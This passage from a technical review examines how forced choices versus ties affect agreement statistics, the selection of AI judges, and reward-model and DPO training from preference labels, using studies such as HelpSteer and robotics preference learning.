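Judge 1 accepts exactly the same labels for the comment as the human raters do, but always picks "toxic" when it accepts both. Judge 2 never accepts both labels, but it matches the forced human answers perfectly, so the standard check selects it. If a website hides any comment that at least half of raters could accept as toxic, Judge 1 would hide this one, as the human raters would, and Judge 2 would leave it up.

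Collecting more forced answers would not reveal the mistake. If 30% of people pick "toxic", they may all be certain, or many may accept both labels, and the researcher cannot tell which without knowing F. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found the same problem with guesses in perception experiments.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial AI models as judges. They used the usual agreement measures to select a judge, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a quality is. Judges selected using forced-choice answers performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

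An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the tests in more detail, with eight judges. Most tasks asked about one text at a time, for example whether it was fluent, relevant or factually consistent. The researchers asked each AI model ten times per item in both formats, and the models differed widely in how they resolved ambiguity. When a judge had given the negative answer on fluency, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. (For the human raters in the toxicity example, the equivalent figure is 43%.)

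On that fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error.

The experiment partly simulated human judgments. Existing datasets contain only forced human answers, so the researchers assumed different values for how often people would have accepted another option. The results show what happens if people resolve ambiguity differently from AI judges, but not how often they do. The researchers also measured performance against the labels people would accept, which favors response sets. Someone who wants people's single best answer might reasonably choose a different judge.

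The proposed remedy requires little extra annotation. In the earlier version, 100 items that people rated in both formats were enough to estimate F and select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Researchers who can still change the task are advised to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

The definition of a tie matters as much as whether annotators have a tie option. An annotator who sees a small difference between two answers may find both "A is better" and "tie" reasonable, and must still pick one. Hui and Berberich's crowd workers were probably in this position, since they barely agreed on which pairs were ties.

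### How do automatic judges use ties?

AI judges can declare ties much less often than people do. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,103 single-question comparisons from Search Arena, where visitors compare AI models that search the web. The visitors called 20.5% of these comparisons ties and another 11.4% "both bad". GPT-4.1 judged the same answers and called only 4.25% of the comparisons either a tie or "both bad".

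The researchers compared GPT-4.1 with a method that lists the relevant facts for each question and scores each answer by how many it contains. Scores within 0.07 of each other counted as a tie. In 3,475 comparisons, the human visitor had picked a winner:

| Result when the visitor picked a winner | GPT-4.1 | Counting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 2,298 (66%) | 1,862 (54%) |
| Opposite winner | 1,102 (32%) | 817 (24%) |
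| Tie | about 75 (2%) | about 796 (23%) |
| Same winner, leaving out ties | 68% | 70% |

GPT-4.1 reversed 285 more human verdicts than the fact-counting method, but it also matched 436 more. Leaving out ties, the two were about equally good at picking the winner. GPT-4.1 reversed more verdicts mainly because it almost always named a winner, even when the other method declared a tie.

The instructions probably contributed. They told GPT-4.1 to consider a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave "nearly identical information with minor differences", whereas visitors to the website could declare a tie for any reason.

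Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, show that instructions strongly affect whether newer AI judges call ties. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on pairs of answers in which one had source labels or other signs of citation. In one set, both answers had the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Extra length alone did not explain the preference, which was strongest when the answer named its sources.

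The researchers then tried five increasingly strict prompts. The loosest asked for a preference, and the strictest told the judges to declare a tie unless the answers differed substantively. With stricter prompts, worse answers with citations no longer won. The judges also stayed accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, choosing the correct one at least 93% of the time.

The drawback of stricter prompts appeared in subtler cases, where both answers reached the correct conclusion but the one with citations left out a necessary step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. Stricter prompts turned some of these real differences into ties, and this began before the strictest prompt. Tests limited to identical content and obvious errors would have missed this.

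Zhao, Wang and Chen got better results by having the judge first rewrite both answers in a common form without the citation formatting, then compare the rewritten versions. This recovered 96.5% to 100% of the preferences for the better answer, but it required a second request to the AI model.

Other judges declare many ties without such a prompt. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), AI models compared search passages of different relevance and called 24% to over 45% of the pairs ties. When they named a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time, and Qwen reached 93% on one dataset. Hui and Berberich's crowd workers also missed differences more often than they got them backwards. The AI models' stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong choices, so it didn't help identify the remaining errors.

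Ties become even more common when a judge grades each answer on its own. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs received identical scores. When the judge had to find the best of four answers, two or more tied for the top score 99% of the time. Comparing two answers directly almost always produced a winner and recovered differences that the scores had missed, so many of the ties came from the coarse scale rather than from the judge's inability to tell the answers apart.

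AI judges, like people, agree more often when ties are excluded. *MindTailor* (2026) used three AI judges to compare its emotional support system's answers with those of other systems. Pairs of judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time when ties counted as a third answer, and 82% to 91% when neither judge declared a tie, slightly more than the people in the MT-Bench study.

### What does training learn from a coin toss?

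Developers also use preferences to train AI models. A common method first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A with probability

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores in place of the logarithms of strengths. If the annotator chose A, the standard training loss is −log σ(d). Training reduces this loss by making d larger.

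Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and an annotator who must choose one picks A by coin toss. The reward model should give both the same score, but its training loss on this answer keeps falling as d, A's score minus B's, grows. The loss is 0.69 at d = 0 and 0.13 at d = 2, and it approaches zero only as d goes to infinity. A single forced answer therefore trains the model to score A higher than B, even though they are equally good.

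When annotators must choose between two equally good responses, the errors in their random labels cancel out over many labels. If half of the labels favor A and half favor B, the average loss is lowest at a reward difference of d = 0, which is correct. But most pairs in a training set get only one label or a few, so a large reward model that sees the same data repeatedly can memorize individual random labels.

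Tie-breaking habits do not cancel out. If a share γ of the labels favors A, the loss is lowest at

d = log(γ / (1 − γ))

If annotators picked the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the reward model would learn to score the longer answer 0.85 higher. Training an AI model to earn high scores would then reward longer answers, even though nobody considered them better.

Random choices by undecided annotators also shrink the score differences learned from real preferences. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, with 40 preferring A, 30 preferring B and 30 having no preference. If the researchers drop the ties, the score difference that best fits the labels is log(40/30), or 0.29. If the 30 undecided people choose at random instead, the labels split 55 to 45 and the difference falls to 0.20.

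### Training with ties

Many developers avoid the problem by discarding close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who kept only pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better", and those of Qwen2, who paired the answers that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. This keeps arbitrary choices out of the training data but wastes paid-for judgments. It also discards the information in ties, which indicate that two answers deserve similar scores.

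Chen and colleagues added ties to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains an AI model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it, compared with a fixed reference model, usually the version before training:

score = β × log(probability now / probability under the reference model)

β is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The difference between the two answers' scores again gives d, and the loss is again −log σ(d).

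The versions with ties replace σ(d) with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson probabilities. Training then tries to increase d for a win and bring it back to zero for a tie. The formulas for ties are simpler than they look, because both build the loss for a tie from the losses for a win by each side:

Davidson: loss(tie) = ½ × loss(A wins) + ½ × loss(B wins) + constant

Rao-Kupper: loss(tie) = loss(A wins) + loss(B wins) + constant

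The constants do not affect training if the tie parameter is fixed, as it was here. Davidson's version therefore treats a tie as half a win for each answer, much as Fechner scored undecided judgments in the 1850s. The Rao-Kupper version treats a tie as a full win for each answer, so ties have a stronger effect on training.

The table shows how strongly one label pushes d up or down, with the tie parameters set as Chen and colleagues set them, so that equally good answers tie half the time:

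| Current d | Standard DPO, A wins | Rao-Kupper, A wins | Rao-Kupper, tie | Davidson, A wins | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.52 | −0.37 | +0.38 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.29 | −0.67 | +0.27 | −0.23 |

If a model gives two equally good answers the same score, training on a tie leaves the scores unchanged, while training on a random forced choice pushes them apart. If the model favors one of the answers, a tie corrects the error, but a random choice makes it worse half of the time.

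To test this, Chen and colleagues had an AI model translate Chinese and French sentences into English, 32 times each, and scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations of each sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Standard DPO cannot use ties, so for that method they labeled the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. They also trained a model to summarize posts. For that task, the ties were about 14,000 pairs that an earlier DPO model could barely tell apart.

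Adding the tied pairs to standard DPO made the results worse in all three experiments, at nearly every distance from the reference model. This comes close to testing forced choice in training, because standard DPO needs one response in each pair to be labeled as preferred, even when the two are tied. Even the translation pairs, whose labels followed a small difference in measured quality rather than being random, did more harm than good.

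The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions could use the same pairs, labeled as ties, without this loss of quality. Training on these pairs also kept the models closer to the reference model, including in standard DPO. The formula for d explains why. If people are equally likely to choose either answer, γ is ½ and the ideal d is zero, so the model should keep the relative probabilities it started with.

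The new losses therefore help mostly by preventing the harm that ties cause. Developers who already discard close pairs avoid the same harm, although they give up the extra pull toward the reference model. The ties in these experiments came from automatic scores, so they all meant "about equally good". Human ties can also mean "I can't tell" or "I didn't look closely", and a loss that pulls the two responses' scores together would be wrong for many of those.

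The same approach works for ordinal labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Instead of one threshold, the reward model has several. If a difference between t₁ and t₂ counts as "slightly better", then

P(A is slightly better) = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d)

With thresholds of 1 and 3, this label pulls d toward 2, so it can widen or narrow the gap between the scores, while "much better" always widens it. The standard loss treats both labels as the same win. But the extra detail helps only if annotators mean similar things by the labels, and even Carterette's experienced assessors rarely agreed on which pages were "definitely better".

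## Can graded or two-step questions do better than either format?

Graded and two-step questions record more information than forced choice or a tie button, but there is little good evidence that they make judgments more consistent. Three designs are common. On a strength scale without a midpoint, annotators mark one item as slightly better, better or much better. A scale with a midpoint adds the option "about the same". In a two-step question, annotators can declare a tie, but those who do then answer, "If you had to choose, which would it be?"

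| Design | Answers | Thresholds | Records ties? | Records faint leanings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 2 | 0 | no | yes, but they look like any other preference |
| Tie button | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| Six-point scale, no midpoint | 6 | 2 | no | yes, mixed with small preferences |
| Five-point scale with "about the same" | 5 | 2 | yes | no |
| Tie, then "if you had to choose" | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |

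The third column assumes that an annotator uses the same thresholds for both items. Each threshold gives two annotators another way to disagree.

### Scales without a midpoint

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a six-point scale to collect training data for the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judged each pair of AI answers. They could mark both answers as invalid but could not call them equally good, because the researchers wanted them to commit to a choice and look for small differences.

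This recovered some preferences that separate ratings had missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

However, averaging the annotators' judgments still produced ties. In 22% of pairs, the average was zero, for example because two annotators slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers left these pairs out of training.

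Most of the imbalance between positions also came from the weakest label, "slightly better". Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and "slightly better" accounted for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap. Annotators would produce this pattern if they tended to choose the second answer when undecided, but stronger AI models may also have written more of the second answers.

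Annotators rated direction and strength together on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, and they agreed only moderately. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the pair if these spanned more than two points. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose judgments averaged zero.

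Random answers would look almost as consistent after this treatment. If three people pressed the six buttons at random, the sets that passed the first filter would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. With five annotators, every pair passes, because at least three will always favor the same answer and their strengths can differ by at most two points. The unfiltered 0.489 is therefore more informative.

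*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale and filter for more than 40,000 comparisons. Two companies supplied the annotators. Those from Scale AI most often chose "better", while those from Translated, who judged answers in languages other than English, chose "slightly better" more often. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. If training was the reason, the same label means different things in different parts of the dataset.

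Strength labels can still help in training. On the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues compared the standard loss with two versions that use the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

weighted loss = −m log σ(d)

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

The weighted loss makes strong preferences count more in training, and the margin loss trains the model to score the two answers further apart when the preference is strong. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, the standard loss scored 91.5, the weighted one 92.7 and the margin one 91.5. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised these scores to 92.7, 93.7 and 93.0. The benefit of strength labels thus depends on how training uses them, and many developers don't use them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early project that collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then kept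 only which answer was preferred.

### The HelpSteer3 audit

If strength labels measure how clear a preference is, strong judgments should predict other people's choices better than weak ones do. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on part of HelpSteer3. They hid one annotator's judgment at a time and checked whether it favored the same answer as the other annotators' judgments. They counted only cases where the other annotators agreed on which answer was better, which left 7,165 hidden judgments from 2,467 comparisons.

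| Average strength of the other judgments | Hidden judgments | Same direction | Random answers after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

Strong judgments predicted the hidden direction 3.65 percentage points better than weak ones (95% interval 3.0 to 4.3). Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels are informative, but caution that the 100% rates apply only where the other annotators agree.

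The filter alone can explain the perfect rates. Suppose two annotators chose "better" for answer A (2 points) and a third chose "slightly better" for answer B (−1 point). Their judgments span three points, so the filter would have removed this set. A hidden judgment can contradict the other two only if all three annotators chose "slightly better". The audit's 118 contrary judgments are all in the weakest group, as this rule requires.

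If three annotators answered at random and their judgments went through the same filter, the gap would be 10 points (last column), which is larger than the real gap. Without the judgments that the filter removed, the audit therefore cannot show whether strong judgments are more reliable.

### Do people repeat strong preferences more often?

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this problem, because it compares people with themselves. The counts behind its repeat rates of 74% and 59% were small:

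| First answer | Repeated | Same side again |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 34 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 17 (59%) |

The 15-point gap is in the expected direction, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37 points, even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent. They probably aren't, since they came from only ten people. Establishing a gap of this size would take about 150 repeats of each kind.

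The 59% is also less poor than it looks. Even a change as small as "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. If people had answered at random the second time and chosen the midpoint 18% of the time, as participants did in the main study, only 41% would have chosen the same side again.

All 75 repeats began with a stated preference, so the retest does not show how often people repeat a tie. It also cannot show whether the scale made them more consistent than forced choice would have.

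The researchers nevertheless used the result to decide which data to trust. They developed and tested their reward model on the 291 clear preferences out of 673 stated preferences. A strength scale makes this kind of selection possible, but here it meant discarding more than half of the preferences.

### Sliders and "about equal" in robotics

Robotics researchers compared these answer formats earlier because a robot learning from a person can ask only a few questions. The robot typically shows the person two ways of doing a task and asks which they prefer.

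In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) compared strict questions with ones that allowed the answer "About Equal". They used 100 simulated users in each of four robot tasks, such as driving a car or tossing objects into baskets. When "About Equal" was allowed, the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers and the robot learned faster.

The drop in wrong answers follows from how the users were simulated, which was with the Rao-Kupper model and t = 1. If one option is better by 1, such a user picks the worse option 27% of the time under forced choice but 12% of the time with the extra answer. Correct choices also fall, from 73% to 50%, and the remaining 38% of answers are ties. Real people may have different thresholds, and the study's human participants, 15 in the computer simulations and 12 with a real robot, answered only strict questions, without the extra answer.

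The human experiments instead tested a better way of choosing the questions. An older method could ask whether a robot should move at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which few people can answer. Bıyık and colleagues had the robot favor questions that the person could easily answer but whose answers it could not predict. Participants found these questions easier and preferred the behavior the robot learned from them. This approach avoids many ties without changing the answer options, but it suits training better than evaluation, because leaving out close pairs would distort a comparison of two similar AI models.

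*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways for people to teach a robot how to serve a drink. Participants either chose between two videos, with "About Equal" allowed, or moved a 21-position slider toward the video they preferred. The first experiment had 18 participants and the second had 14, and each person answered ten questions per method.

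| | Choice with "About Equal" | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the person's later answers | worse | better (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of use | slightly better (p < 0.01) | worse |
| Ability to express preferences | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction with what the robot learned | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The slider may have predicted later answers better partly because those answers, in the main test, were also slider positions. The slider was also imprecise. The researchers assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, or three and a half slider positions, and said that this high value might mean their model of users was wrong. The model also has to estimate another personal threshold, which is how large a difference each person needs before moving the slider all the way.

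*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the time people take to choose as a measure of preference strength, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. The paper argues that asking for confidence scores or ratings adds effort and complicates the interface.

But some people are faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. It ranks that person's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the fastest choices the largest score differences. In tests with simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. The same idea could help with strength labels, because comparing "slightly better" and "much better" only within one person's answers would not require everyone to use the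 same thresholds.

Other robotics researchers still discourage ties. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could press the space bar to call two robot movements equal, but were told to avoid it. The screen also showed each movement's score as a guide for close pairs. When undecided volunteers follow the score, their labels add no human judgment to what the computer already has. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead tells people, before they compare, which feature the robot is uncertain about.

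### Asking for a choice after a tie

A two-step question has four possible answers, as does a four-point strength scale without a midpoint, but the middle answers mean different things. An annotator who picks "slightly better" on the scale claims a small difference, while one who reports a tie and then makes a choice can express a leaning without claiming that it matters.

A follow-up question may add little time if people have already read both items. Hui and Berberich's crowd workers took about two seconds to answer after reading and declared ties on 39% of pairs. If a second question after each tie had taken about as long to answer, it would have added less than a second, or about 2.5%, to the average time per pair.

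The closest published test is the preference question in *SAM Audio*, although its evaluators rated both outputs instead of declaring ties. The paper reports that the question raised agreement and widened the average gap between the two ratings by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. It measures agreement with Gwet's AC2, another statistic that corrects for chance, but gives neither the agreement scores nor the number of evaluators, so readers can't judge how large or certain the improvement was.

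In a two-step design, people may also avoid ties to save work if only ties lead to a second question. In the appendix, the team gives this as a reason for always asking the preference question, even after different ratings, but says it did not test the concern. The main text, though, describes the question as following tied scores. Always asking the second question removes the incentive to avoid ties but takes more time.

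### Three measures from the same answers

Suppose Ella and Felix answer two-step questions about ten pairs. "Tie (A)" means that the annotator declared a tie and then chose A.

| Pair | Ella | Felix | Same answer, counting ties | Same choice, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes | yes |
| 2 | B | B | yes | yes |
| 3 | A | A | yes | yes |
| 4 | B | B | yes | yes |
| 5 | A | Tie (A) | no | yes |
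| 6 | B | Tie (B) | no | yes |
| 7 | A | Tie (B) | no | no |
| 8 | Tie (A) | Tie (A) | yes | yes |
| 9 | Tie (B) | Tie (A) | yes | no |
| 10 | Tie (B) | Tie (B) | yes | yes |

The analyst can calculate three things from this table:

- Weak agreement uses only the first step. Ella and Felix agree on 7 of 10 pairs, and kappa is 0.56.
- Strict agreement uses the final choices. They agree on 8 of 10 pairs, and kappa is 0.60.
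- The reliability of leanings uses the six pairs on which at least one of them declared a tie. Their choices match on four.

Both agreement rates come from the same people judging the same pairs, so better workers in one format cannot explain the difference. But strict agreement calculated this way is only an estimate of what forced choice would give. People who have just declared a tie may choose carelessly, when they might have looked at the pair again if they had no tie button.

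Six pairs are far too few to test the leanings. Suppose leanings are right 60% of the time, close to the accuracy of forced guesses in several perception experiments, and definite preferences are right 90% of the time. If mistakes are independent, two people's leanings will match 52% of the time, and a leaning will match another person's definite preference 58% of the time. By Lee's formula, showing that the first rate is above 50% would take about 6,600 pairs of leanings, while showing the same for the second would take about 410 comparisons between a leaning and a definite preference. Evaluators should therefore check leanings mainly against other people's definite preferences. Matches can also come from shared tie-breaking habits, such as choosing the longer answer.
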